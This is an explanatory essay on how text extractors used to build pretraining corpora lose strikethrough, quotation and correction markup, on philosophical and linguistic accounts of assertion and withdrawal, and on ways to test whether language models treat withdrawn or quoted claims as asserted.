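# Editorial markup lost in text extraction, and what language models take as asserted

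## How a web page becomes training text

A large language model learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of writing, most of it from web pages. On those pages, authors use editorial marks to show readers how they regard their words. They strike through a phrase to withdraw it, put quotation marks around someone else's claim, retract an error in a boxed notice, and add a date to show when the text last changed. Before training, a program called an extractor turns each page's code into plain text, often keeping the words but dropping these marks. A withdrawn or disputed claim can then reach the model looking like any other sentence. Few experiments have directly tested whether the model comes to treat such claims as true.

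### Words, tags and styles

Authors write web pages in HTML, which divides a document into nested parts called elements. The *Introduction* to the HTML standard, which the browser makers' group WHATWG maintains, explains that a start tag such as `<p>` opens an element and an end tag such as `</p>` closes it. Attributes inside the start tag pair a name with a value, such as the address a link leads to. A browser reads the source and builds a tree in which elements contain other elements and the page's text.

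A second language, CSS, controls how that tree looks on screen, including its colors and whether a line is drawn through words. *&lt;s&gt; HTML strikethrough element*, a page on the web documentation site MDN, gives an example in which a style rule strikes out every element with the class "sold-out". The element itself may contain nothing to show that its words no longer apply.

CSS can display text that isn't in the page's source. The W3C draft *CSS Generated Content Module Level 3* uses quotation marks as an example. A page's author wraps the words "Quote me!" in a `q` element without typing quotation marks, and the browser adds them in English or Norwegian style, depending on the page's language.

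An editorial mark can sit in typed characters, in an element, in an attribute or only in a style rule. When a program copies only the words, the typed characters are the only marks it is sure to keep.

### A sample page

Consider an invented story from a local newspaper, with its HTML in full:

```html
<!DOCTYPE html>
<html lang="en">
<head>
  <title>Beam falls from Mill Lane footbridge</title>
  <meta property="article:published_time" content="2026-03-02">
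  <meta property="article:modified_time" content="2026-03-04">
  <style>
    blockquote p::before { content: open-quote; }
    blockquote p::after  { content: close-quote; }
    aside { float: right; width: 12em; border: 1px solid; }
  </style>
</head>
<body>
  <nav><a href="/">Home</a> <a href="/local">Local news</a></nav>
  <article>
    <h1>Beam falls from Mill Lane footbridge</h1>
    <p>Published <time datetime="2026-03-02">2 March 2026</time>,
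       updated <time datetime="2026-03-04">4 March 2026</time></p>
    <aside>
      <h2>Correction</h2>
      <p>Nobody was hurt when the beam fell.
         We reported three injuries in error.</p>
    </aside>
    <p>A steel beam fell from the Mill Lane footbridge on Monday
       morning. Three people were hurt.</p>
    <p>The bridge will reopen on <del>Friday</del> Saturday.</p>
    <p>Harrow Works, the contractor that maintains the bridge,
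       issued a statement.</p>
    <blockquote>
      <p>Every beam passed inspection in February.
         Floodwater loosened the bolts.</p>
    </blockquote>
    <p>The council has no record of an inspection since 2024,
       and the river has not flooded this winter.</p>
  </article>
  <footer>Mill Lane Courier</footer>
</body>
</html>
```

In a browser, "Friday" is crossed out, with "Saturday" next to it. The contractor's statement appears as an indented block between quotation marks that come only from the two style rules. The correction is in a bordered box on the right. The editors did not change the sentence about three injured people, so a reader has to read the box together with the story to learn that nobody was hurt.

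The choice of elements follows the standards. MDN recommends `del` for edits to a document and the similar `s` element for things that are no longer accurate or relevant. The correction box uses `aside`, which W3C's *The aside element* defines as content only tangentially related to the surrounding content. That definition fits a correction poorly, though a newspaper that wants a side box has an obvious reason to use the element.

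### From the crawl to plain text

Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, collect web pages with their own crawlers. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that many other dataset builders start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has gathered snapshots of websites since 2007. Common Crawl offers each crawl in several formats. WARC files hold the raw page with its full HTML. According to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024), WET files hold only the body text, without any HTML code. Anyone who starts from WET files has therefore already lost the `del` and `blockquote` tags.

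A WET record opens with a short header, followed by the page's plain text. In one sample from Common Crawl, the header gives the page's address and a timestamp from December 2013. The timestamp is the crawl date, the day the crawler saved the page, which may be long after publication. The conversion code is public. In *WARC to WET transformation (HTML to plain text)*, Smatanik (2016) asked how the conversion worked, and Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl pointed to a modified version of software from the Internet Archive and the International Internet Preservation Consortium.

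Dataset builders can instead run their own extractor on the WARC files. This takes more computing, and they usually do it to remove boilerplate, such as the menus, footers and sidebars that repeat across a site. To test whether the extra computing is worthwhile, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), either from WET files or from text that the extractor trafilatura had taken from WARC files. Both sets went through the same English-language filter and no other substantial cleaning. The models trained on trafilatura's text did clearly better on benchmarks.

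Open corpora mostly use three rule-based extractors. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how each finds the main content of a page. jusText splits the page into blocks and classifies each one by features such as length, link density and the share of very common words. Trafilatura uses rules that balance missing some content against letting in junk. It keeps lists, tables and comments as well as prose, and can fall back on other extractors, including jusText. Resiliparse is built for speed and uses simple rules about tags and text patterns.

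According to its *HTML2Text* manual page, Resiliparse returns nearly all visible text in its basic mode. A main-content setting removes navigation, sidebars, footers, some advertisements and those invisible elements that the program can detect "without rendering the page". An extractor that doesn't render the page also leaves out any lines or quotation marks that CSS would add. All three tools select text based on where it sits and what it resembles, not on whether the author still endorses it.

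### Filters and duplicates

Filtering comes next. For FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, Penedo and colleagues blocked the addresses of adult sites, kept pages that a classifier scored at 0.65 or above for English, and applied quality and repetition rules from an earlier DeepMind corpus. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these steps.

Some filters also remove individual lines from a page. C4, an early and widely used corpus, includes only lines that end in a terminal punctuation mark. When Penedo and colleagues tried this rule, it removed around 30% of their tokens. Freeburg (2026) points out in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that the rule also removes headings, because they do not end in full stops. On the sample page, it would delete the heading "Correction" at the top of the box and the line with the two dates, even if an extractor had kept both.

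Much web text exists in many copies, so builders then remove duplicates. For exact copies they compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from the text. Near-copies need a looser method, and FineWeb uses one called MinHash. The program collects every run of five consecutive words in a page, computes 112 hash values from them and sorts these into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if they agree on all eight values in any group. If $s$ is the share of five-word runs that two pages have in common, the chance of a match is

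$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}.$$

That comes to about 5% for pages that are half alike and 77% for pages that are three-quarters alike.

A news story before and after its correction can easily be such a pair, so it matters which copy is kept. FineWeb keeps one at random, but its builders compared pages only within each crawl snapshot, so versions from different crawls can both remain. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says that the training corpus Dolma 3 keeps the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-duplicates. Where the two versions are alike enough to match, this rule tends to keep the corrected one, although nobody appears to have chosen it for that reason. Heuristic filters cut Dolma 3's web pool from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut it to 9.7 billion.

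### Tokens and prediction

A tokenizer cuts the surviving text into tokens and replaces each with a number. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

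where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next. The loss falls when the model gives that token a higher probability. The formula has no term for truth, or for whether the author meant the words. Such information can reach the model only through other tokens, such as "in error" in the correction box, and only if those tokens are still there.

Freeburg represents a document as a pair, the content $c$ and the operator $f$ that produced the stored version from it. Training uses only $f(c)$. Two teams that run different extractors on the same pages therefore get different training sets.

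### Which corpora use which extractor

Li and colleagues report that the text in C4, RedPajama and Dolma came from WET files, while the text in RefinedWeb and FineWeb was extracted with trafilatura. According to Freeburg, the DCLM team chose Resiliparse because it ran eight times faster than trafilatura at the same benchmark quality. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC team chose jusText because it produced 28.6% more high-quality tokens. FineWeb's code doesn't turn on formatted output when it calls trafilatura, so it gets the default, plain text.

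Freeburg also found that no dataset card (the documentation published with a corpus) for the main open corpora reports how much structural markup the text contains. Freeburg counted headings, list markers, horizontal rules and block-quote prefixes, and found some markup in about 4% of C4's documents and about 21% of FineWeb's. The count did not include strikethroughs.

*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) lists Dolma as a corpus extracted with Resiliparse. That is correct for Dolma 3, but Li and colleagues place the original Dolma among the corpora built from WET files.

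Most newer general corpora still use the familiar tools. *CuraWeb* (2026) applies Resiliparse to twelve years of Common Crawl. *CORTEX* (2026) also uses Resiliparse, but adds trafilatura because Resiliparse does not reliably recover metadata such as the publication date. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) uses trafilatura for recent Turkish pages and rejects WET text because it contains leftover menu text. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that Nvidia extended Nemotron-CC with eight newer snapshots, using the same pipeline.

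Dataset builders have taken more care with mathematics and code, since a lost line break or symbol can ruin a formula or a program. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a pipeline that renders each page in Lynx, a text-only browser, and then uses a language model to standardize the notation. Nvidia adapted the pipeline for pages with code, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

Small language models have also begun to replace the rules. In AICC, a model of 0.6 billion parameters labels each block of a page as main content or not. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the same size for both extraction and cleaning. The model first drops lines outside the main content, then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites the page. But its input is text with the HTML tags already stripped, so it has no `del` tag to use when it processes "Friday".

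| Corpus | Year | How the builders get the text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2020 | WET files | Li and colleagues |
| The Pile (web part) | 2020 | jusText | Freeburg |
| RedPajama | 2023 | WET files | Li and colleagues |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | trafilatura | Li and colleagues |
| Dolma | 2024 | WET files | Li and colleagues |
| FineWeb | 2024 | trafilatura | Penedo and colleagues |
| DCLM | 2024 | Resiliparse, main-content setting | Li and colleagues |
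| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | jusText | Li and colleagues |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 2025 | Lynx, then a language model | *Nemotron-CC-Math* |
| AICC | 2025 | MinerU-HTML, a 0.6B model | Ma and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 (web part) | 2025 | Resiliparse | *Olmo 3* |
| Nemotron-CC-Code | 2025 | Lynx, then the language model Phi-4 | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| CORTEX | 2026 | Resiliparse, plus trafilatura for metadata | *CORTEX* |
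| CuraWeb | 2026 | Resiliparse | *CuraWeb* |
| MoganBert-TR (recent crawls) | 2026 | trafilatura | *MoganBert-TR* |
| ReScraper | 2026 | a 0.6B model for extraction and cleaning | Yu and colleagues |

All of these are public, but the companies behind the leading commercial models mostly do not disclose their pipelines. Penedo and colleagues describe data curation as a closely guarded trade secret, even for some models whose parameters anyone can download. A few details are known. OpenAI used two other extractors, Dragnet and Newspaper, for GPT-2's web text. Meta's Llama 3 team found that Markdown, which marks formatting with ordinary typed characters, hurt a model trained mainly on web text, and wrote, in a passage Freeburg quotes, "we remove all markdown markers". Markdown commonly marks struck-through words with two tildes on each side. If Meta's rule covered those tildes, it would have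 removed the strikethrough even from pages where an extractor had kept it.

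## What it means for a text, or a model, to assert something

The sentence "Three people were hurt" means the same thing whether the Mill Lane newspaper prints it as news, quotes it from a witness or retracts it two days later. The newspaper claims it is true only in the first case. Philosophers call what a sentence means its content, and what a speaker does with it, such as claiming, asking or supposing, its force. Extractors are good at keeping content, but the editorial marks they lose mostly carry force.

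### Asserting

The logician Gottlob Frege drew this distinction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* illustrates it with a conditional. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" asserts the whole sentence but not that it is raining, which the speaker may not know. A program that kept the words "it is raining" but lost the "if" would produce a claim the speaker did not make.

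Defining assertion as presenting something as true is too loose, according to the encyclopedia, because an obsolete label on a bottle also presents something as true, even when nobody means the label to apply any more. Bare text, meaning words extracted without the mark that qualified them, can likewise present something as true when nobody means it to apply.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of language and machine learning, sorts the more exact theories of assertion into four families, which define it by its norms, its effects, its causes, or the commitments that come with it.

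The best-known norm, proposed by Timothy Williamson, is that one should assert only what one knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives some of the evidence from ordinary conversation. Listeners can properly ask "How do you know?" even if the speaker never mentioned knowing, and a speaker who then falls back on "I think so" is making a weaker claim. Rival theories require only a justified belief. In an experiment by John Turri, most participants said that a woman should not tell a guest she owned a certain watch when her inventory listed it by mistake. When other researchers reworded the question and removed a hint that the inventory was unreliable, most participants sided with the weaker rule. The newspaper broke Williamson's rule when it reported three injuries, but it may have met the weaker one if it got the number from the police.

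Commitment theories explain assertion by what the speaker takes on. John Searle describes a family of speech acts that commit the speaker, to varying degrees, to something being true. Robert Brandom holds that an asserter takes on a duty to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and licenses listeners to claim whatever follows from it. John MacFarlane adds that the speaker may sometimes pass a challenge on to someone whose word they relied on, but can escape the commitment only by withdrawing the assertion. Commitment is the more useful idea for editorial marks because it explains what a withdrawal takes away.

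It also separates asserting from its neighbors, as these variations on the footbridge story illustrate:

| Act | Example | What the newspaper has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting | Three people were hurt. | That three people were hurt |
| Mentioning | The phrase "three people were hurt" appeared in our first edition. | Only what it says about the phrase |
| Reporting | A witness said three people were hurt. | That the witness said so |
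| Supposing | If three people were hurt, the council must hold an inquiry. | Only the link between injuries and inquiry |
| Denying | It is not true that three people were hurt. | That the number is wrong |
| Withdrawing | We take back our report of three injuries. | Nothing about injuries |

### Taking a claim back

*Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) examines withdrawal through short dialogues. In one, Shannon says that Albert should arrive in 15 minutes, and Raymond offers to set the table. Shannon then takes the claim back because Albert has texted to say he is stuck at work. Raymond says he'll set the table anyway. Shannon can't reply that she never said Albert was coming. Her withdrawal cancels her commitment, but she still made the remark, and Raymond may already have acted on it.

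Withdrawing a claim also differs from denying it, since a denial is a new claim about the world and a withdrawal takes back an earlier speech act. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues cite the philosopher Teresa Marques, who argues that a speaker may properly withdraw a claim that is true. For example, an editor might strike out a casualty figure because its source has stopped responding, even though the figure could still be right.

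Suppose a reader asks the newspaper how many people the beam hurt. If the newspaper has denied the injuries, it must be ready to defend the denial. If it has only withdrawn its report, it doesn't have to take a position on the injuries, though the reader can fairly ask why it printed the number. If it had never run the story, it would have nothing to defend or explain. The correction box on the sample page contains both a denial ("Nobody was hurt") and a withdrawal ("in error"). The `del` element around "Friday" marks only a withdrawal, and the word "Saturday" next to it is the new claim.

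A withdrawal also has to be available to the right people. In another of the dialogues, Heather promises Jack that she will repair his car, then later tells only Jonah that she takes it back. Jack is still right to count on her. For a politician's public claim, Bussière-Caraes and colleagues think it is enough if the original audience could in principle learn of the withdrawal. The newspaper's correction meets that standard, but like Jack, a model that receives the story without the correction box has no information about the withdrawal.

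### How linguists measure author commitment

Linguists have developed labels for author commitment, the degree to which a writer stands behind a claim. *From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008) introduced FactBank, which labels 8,837 events in 208 documents. Each label combines a degree of certainty with a polarity. CT+ means that a source presents the event as certain, CT− as certainly not the case, and PR+ as probable. Uu means that the source doesn't know or doesn't commit.

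The annotators first marked the words that introduce a source, such as "said" or "believes". They then identified each source, and finally gave every event one label per relevant source. This matters most when the sources disagree, as in one of the paper's examples: "Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy." Whether everything was OK gets three labels:

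- CT+ for the G-7 leaders, as Izvestiya describes them
- CT− for Izvestiya, as the author describes it
- Uu for the author, who takes no side

By default, the author counts as a source for every event, and readers learn what other sources claim only through the author. In another example, Slobodan Milosevic's son claims that his father, the former Yugoslav president, was murdered in detention. Saurí and Pustejovsky point out that a program will infer that the murder happened unless it can link the murder to the son's statement. An extractor that drops the attribution creates the same problem for whoever reads its output.

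Two annotators labeled part of the corpus independently, and Saurí and Pustejovsky measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For the final labels, kappa was 0.82. In a sample of the disagreements, about two thirds came from sentences that really were ambiguous, often because it was unclear how much of a sentence a phrase like "according to an investigator" covered.

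*The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) covers only the author's side. Its 1,200 passages come from the *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction and telephone conversations. Each ends in a sentence that puts a claim under a verb such as "know" or "think", with that verb itself under a negation, a question, an "if" or a word like "might". At least eight people rated how certain the speaker was of the claim, from +3 (certain it is true) to −3 (certain it is false). In one passage, a speaker hears a girl called Artemis laugh and says, "I didn't know she had a sense of humor." The speaker denies having known this before, but the natural reading is that the speaker now thinks Artemis has a sense of humor.

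A journalist wonders why people give their credit-card numbers to strangers on the phone, and asks whether they really believe that the number is "just for verification". The journalist plainly doesn't believe it, though the victims may. The raters scored only the journalist's certainty, whereas FactBank would label the victims' belief separately.

Single words are poor guides to commitment. Linguists class "know" as a verb that presupposes the claim after it, but the ratings for "know" vary widely. "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds" got the maximum of +3, while "How do you know the baby was born here?" averaged −0.25. In about two thirds of the 982 passages that de Marneffe and colleagues analyzed, raters disagreed about whether the speaker was committed to the claim. Any test of a model's reading needs to allow for this disagreement, since the "right answer" may be an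 average of conflicting human judgments. The corpus is also of limited help with quotation marks, because its builders discarded passages in which the final sentence was inside a direct quotation and the context was not.

### Three things "the model takes it as asserted" can mean

These methods measure what a text commits its author to. When people say that a model takes a claim as asserted, they may mean any of three things. The model may misread a passage in its context as asserting the claim. It may state the claim after training on the passage, when the passage is no longer in its context. Or it may also maintain the claim when challenged and rely on it to answer questions that don't mention it.

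| Meaning | What the tester does | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Puts the marked passage in the prompt and asks what the author claims | Passages where the author does and does not stand behind the same words |
| Stating after training | Trains the model on the passage, then asks about the claim without showing it | Copies of the model trained with the marks, without the marks, and without the passage |
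| Holding up | Challenges the answer, and asks questions whose answers depend on the claim | The same questions about claims the model learned from plain assertions |

A test of whether a model misreads a text must use a version that still contains the editorial mark. If an extractor has removed the correction box, a model that takes "Three people were hurt" as the newspaper's claim has read the remaining text correctly, and the error comes from the extraction.

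The test after training needs a claim that the model couldn't have picked up elsewhere. Let $p$ be the claim and $q$ a question about it, and write $P(p \mid q)$ for the probability that a model's answer states $p$. Two differences are of interest:

$$P_{\text{bare}}(p \mid q) - P_{\text{none}}(p \mid q) \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{bare}}(p \mid q) - P_{\text{marked}}(p \mid q).$$

The difference on the left shows whether the model learned the claim from the bare text. The difference on the right isolates the effect of losing the mark, so if it is near zero, keeping the mark would not have helped. Experiments that train models on invented claims can measure both differences.

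To test whether a model keeps to the claim, a tester might ask whether the footbridge accident belongs on a list of local accidents that injured people. The tester can also ask "Are you sure?" without offering new evidence. Models sometimes abandon correct answers when challenged this way, so the comparison with plainly asserted claims is necessary.

A model's result on one of these tests does not determine its results on the others. A model that can read the whole Mill Lane page perfectly might still say that three people were hurt if it was trained on a version without the box containing the correction. A model may also misread a page in its prompt but retain nothing from seeing the same page once among trillions of training tokens. It may repeat "three people were hurt" when a question resembles the original wording but leave the bridge off the list of accidents with injuries, in which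 case it has learned a phrase without connecting it to much else. A model that declines to answer the direct question could still put the bridge on the list.

### How well models tell use from mention

The best-documented experiment on reading tests whether models can distinguish using words from mentioning them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, collected 1,826 pairs of texts. One text in each pair used hateful or misleading language, and the other repeated some of it to object to it. A typical objection is that it is inaccurate to call the vaccine "an experimental gene therapy". The researchers had models current at the time classify each text as using or mentioning the harmful language, without giving them worked examples.

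GPT-4, the best of the three models overall, mistook mention for use in 20.00% of the replies to hate speech and 23.44% of the replies to misinformation. It made the opposite mistake in only about 4% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook mention for use in 8.05% of the replies to misinformation, but it classed 49.76% of the actual misinformation as mention. A test that counted only mentions mistaken for use would wrongly rank GPT-3.5 Turbo above GPT-4 on misinformation.

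The mistakes carried over into content moderation. When GPT-4 had misclassified a reply as use, it labeled the reply harmful 15.78% of the time, against 4.54% when it had recognized the mention. It wrongly labeled 25.00% of replies with quotation marks as misinformation, compared with 9.84% of those without. Gligorić and colleagues had expected this, since people tend to quote the harshest language word for word. The difference doesn't show that quotation marks confuse models, because the quoted and unquoted replies had different wording. The samples were also small. The hate-speech percentages are consistent with only seven of 90 replies having quotation marks.

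Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and some examples, and asked it to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly labeled as hate speech fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, and as misinformation from 10.21% to 4.18%, though it also caught slightly less actual hate speech and misinformation. So at least some of the errors came from how the model approached the task, not from an inability to draw the distinction.

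GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also measure something slightly different from author commitment because, as Gligorić and colleagues note, a writer can use or mention words without committing to their truth.

Newer work tests more directly whether language models can tell who believes what. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) tested open, closed and reasoning models on FactBank without giving them training examples. It reports that all of them struggled, particularly with nested beliefs, such as Izvestiya's view of the G-7 leaders. A hybrid system, in which a smaller, specially trained model first located the events, did best. Some of the difficulty may therefore lie in finding the events that the annotators had marked, which is a separate skill from judging commitment.

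A model can also recognize an attribution and then lose it when writing. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States and asked questions a reporter might ask. Of 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 13% for NotebookLM, which cites its sources. One recurring error was what the researchers call attribution drift, such as presenting a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. They did not count this error separately, so at most 30% of answers contained it. Only one annotator checked the answers. Still, the source documents were available with their attributions intact, so the drift can be explained without lossy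 extraction.

*Speaking of Language* (2026), a survey of research on language about language, lists unanswered questions, including how well models tell mention from use and whether they are sensitive to quotation, where a speaker may not share the view being quoted.

### Hard cases

Some editorial marks don't fit the categories neatly. A blogger thanks "my ~~tyrannical~~ patient editor". The blogger typed the word and struck it out in one go, so there was never an earlier assertion to withdraw. This is a pretend withdrawal, closer to irony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who says that Switzerland is known for its aggressive foreign policy without making the literal claim. How far the blogger means "tyrannical" depends on tone and on the reader's knowledge of the editor. Without the strikethrough, the text reads "my tyrannical patient editor", which commits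 the blogger to more than the joke did.

A writer can also quote words and endorse them. If the newspaper writes that an engineer called the bolts "dangerously loose", and adds that its own photographs confirm this, it endorses the engineer's description. FactBank would label the claim CT+ for both the engineer and the author. Losing the quotation marks would hide whose words they were, but would not make an unendorsed claim look endorsed. A test that treated every quotation as something the author rejects would get this case wrong.

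Now suppose that the newspaper had paraphrased the contractor without saying so: "Every beam passed inspection in February." No mark is missing here, because the newspaper never supplied one. A reader or a model is entitled to treat the sentence as the newspaper's own claim. If challenged, the newspaper could refer the reader to the contractor, as MacFarlane's account allows, but it would still have made the assertion. The actual page sets the same sentence in a block quotation, so the contractor is committed to it and the newspaper is not. Once an extractor removes the block formatting, the two versions can look identical.

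### Whether models assert anything themselves

A program that predicts words may be unable to assert anything, which would make it odd to ask what it takes as asserted. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that assertion depends on deciding to say something, whether or not one believes it, and a language model may neither make decisions nor hold beliefs. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) adds that assertion may also require understanding, a grasp of what the listener thinks, or a speaker whom others can penalize for false claims. On the last point, it discusses an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The complaints improve its readings but don't punish it, because the thermometer has nothing to lose.

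On the other side, Williams and Bayne point out that developers train chatbots to be informative, and that chatbots defend and explain their statements, mostly avoid contradicting them, and retract them when shown to be wrong. They settle on an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how children come to assert things. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) accepts "quasi-assertion" as a term for a model's output, and argues that the model's lack of beliefs and intentions doesn't by itself make this an inhuman form of communication.

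The three tests don't depend on how this argument is resolved. In the misreading test, the human author asserts or declines to assert, and the tester only checks whether the model's answer matches that author's commitment. The other two tests record what a model outputs after different kinds of training and in response to different questions. A tester can observe a model defending or retracting a claim without deciding whether any belief underlies the behavior. If a chatbot tells someone that three people were hurt at Mill Lane, that person may repeat a claim the newspaper has withdrawn, whether or not the chatbot counts as having asserted it.

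## Struck-out text

On the Mill Lane page, the line through "Friday" is the only sign that the newspaper has withdrawn its first announcement of when the bridge would reopen. Whether a model receives that information depends on how the author made the line and which extractor processed the page.

### How a page strikes out words

Browsers draw a line through text in two current HTML elements, `s` for things no longer accurate or relevant and `del` for text removed in an edit. WHATWG's *Text-level semantics* illustrates `s` with a drinks seller who strikes out the line "Recommended retail price: $3.99 per bottle" because the bottles now cost $2.99.

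WHATWG's *Edits* pairs `del` with `ins`, which represents an addition. Either can take two optional attributes. `datetime` gives the time of the change, and `cite` gives the address of a page that explains it, such as meeting minutes. WHATWG intends these attributes mainly for private use, such as by a script collecting statistics on a site's edits. An author can put `del` around one word or several paragraphs.

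A reader can infer different things from `s` and `del`. The drinks seller's $3.99 price was accurate until the sale began, so the seller isn't admitting a mistake by striking it out with `s`. `del` shows only that someone removed the words, which may have been false, badly phrased or no longer needed.

Older pages also use a third element, `strike`. Textile's *Insertions and deletions*, a help page for a simple markup language, says that HTML 4 discouraged both `strike` and `s` as purely visual, and that HTML5 made `strike` obsolete. Crawls still contain pages from those years, so an extractor has to handle all three elements. On an old page, `s` may mean only that the author wanted a line through the text.

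Authors can also draw the line with CSS alone:

```html
<span style="text-decoration: line-through">Friday</span>
<span class="old">Friday</span>
```

A `span` has no meaning of its own. If its text is struck out with an inline style, a program can at least find "line-through" in the `style` attribute. But the line may instead come from a stylesheet, often a separate file, which an extractor that doesn't render the page won't apply.

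### Three outcomes

An extractor can do three things with the struck-out day:

```text
Mark kept:      The bridge will reopen on ~~Friday~~ Saturday.
Words dropped:  The bridge will reopen on Saturday.
Bare text:      The bridge will reopen on Friday Saturday.
```

h2m, a program that converts HTML to Markdown, puts double tildes around the contents of `del`, `s` and `strike` alike. This preserves the line but not the difference between an outdated price and a deleted word, and it drops any date or explanation in the attributes. It also relies on the reader, or the model, knowing the notation. Textile uses single hyphens instead, so its users would type `-Friday- +Saturday+`.

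Dropping the struck-out words gives the cleanest sentence and the right day, but it reads as if the newspaper had announced Saturday from the start. Someone who turned up on Friday because of the first announcement would find no trace of that announcement.

A reader of the bare version can tell that something is wrong, but not which day is right or whether the newspaper meant both. Textile's help page has a more famous example, which strikes out "Al Gore" and inserts "George W. Bush". Without the markup, it reads "The news networks declared Al Gore George W. Bush the winner in Florida."

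WHATWG gives the example of a list of fruits that its author has edited into a list of colors. The markup has no space between a deleted word and its replacement, so a program that copied only the characters would produce "List of fruitscolors", followed by items such as "LimeGreen" and "LemonYellow". These run-together words make the damage easy to see. But the author also struck out "Apple" and "Pear" without replacing them, and in bare text they look the same as "Orange" and "Olive", which the author kept. Bare text is most misleading in cases like this, where removing the strikethrough leaves ordinary words.

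### Trafilatura, step by step

The source code of trafilatura, the extractor behind FineWeb and RefinedWeb, is on its documentation site. The code that writes the final text dates from September 2026, when the latest release was 2.2.0, according to the open-source package tracker Ecosyste.ms. The code that rebuilds paragraphs, lists and tables dates from June 2026, before that release. The claims here about struck-out words are based on reading this code, and no documented run confirms them. FineWeb and RefinedWeb predate these versions, so their builders may have got different results.

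Trafilatura processes a page in this order:

1. It parses the HTML into a tree.
2. It cleans the tree, removing some elements with their contents and others while keeping their text.
3. It converts the remaining HTML elements to a smaller set of its own.
4. It finds the main content and rebuilds the paragraphs, lists, quotations and tables.
5. Unless the user has chosen the fast mode, it compares its result with those of other extractors. If the text is still too short (under 250 characters by default), it normally falls back on a simple extraction from the original page.
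6. It writes the result in the format the user has chosen.

In the last step, Trafilatura puts two tildes on each side of the text in a `del` element if the `include_formatting` option is on. This step has no such rule for `s` or `strike`. The conversion in step 3 presumably renames both to `del`, since the other output code also handles only `del`.

The option is off by default. Trafilatura's *Core functions* gives users little reason to turn it on, as the entry for the main function describes it as "only valuable if output_format is set to XML". But the code shows that it affects plain text too. With the default settings, the sentence comes out as "The bridge will reopen on Friday Saturday."

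Turning on the formatting option doesn't keep the tildes in JSON, a common format for datasets, because the function that builds the JSON output always writes its text with formatting off. A dataset builder who wants the tildes has to request text or Markdown and put it into JSON separately. On the command line, choosing Markdown should turn formatting on automatically, according to the notes for version 1.12.0 in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of trafilatura*.

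Like FineWeb's code, NVIDIA's data-processing software leaves the option off in its trafilatura component. According to NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html extractors.trafilatura*, the component keeps every default setting except the one for removing duplicates.

With formatting on, trafilatura also puts a backslash before any tilde the page's author typed, to distinguish it from strikethrough markup. With formatting off, which is the default, it leaves typed tildes unchanged. A corpus made with the default settings can therefore contain double tildes from a forum that displays raw Markdown, but none from `del` elements.

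#### Where the element sits

The June code treats `del` differently in different parts of a page. Inside a paragraph, Trafilatura accepts an element only if its name is on a list of known tags. `del` is probably on that list, because the tilde rule would otherwise rarely apply. If it were missing, the program would also lose the text after the struck-out word, because its parser stores the text after a closing tag with the element before it. Skipping "Friday" would also skip "Saturday", and the sentence would end at "The bridge will reopen on".

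List items have no such check, so their struck-out words stay. In table cells, the code appears to discard a `del` element along with any text that directly follows it. That would suit one of WHATWG's examples, a table of video games whose editor has struck out the whole "Verdict" column. But in a price list, a cell containing `<del>$3.99</del> $2.99` would lose both prices, because the current price directly follows the closing tag.

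When an author puts `del` around whole paragraphs, the June code appears to ignore the outer element and process each paragraph as usual, so the paragraphs would come out as bare text even with formatting on. Strikethrough made with CSS is also lost, because Trafilatura normally removes `span` tags while keeping their text, and clears paragraph attributes, including `style` and `class`.

| Where the author struck out words | Formatting off | Formatting on |
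|---|---|---|
| Inside a paragraph, with `del` | Bare text | Tildes |
| Inside a list item, with `del` | Bare text | Tildes |
| Inside a table cell, with `del` | Words dropped, and possibly the text after them | The same |
| Around whole paragraphs, with `del` | Bare text | Bare text |
| With CSS on a `span` | Bare text | Bare text |

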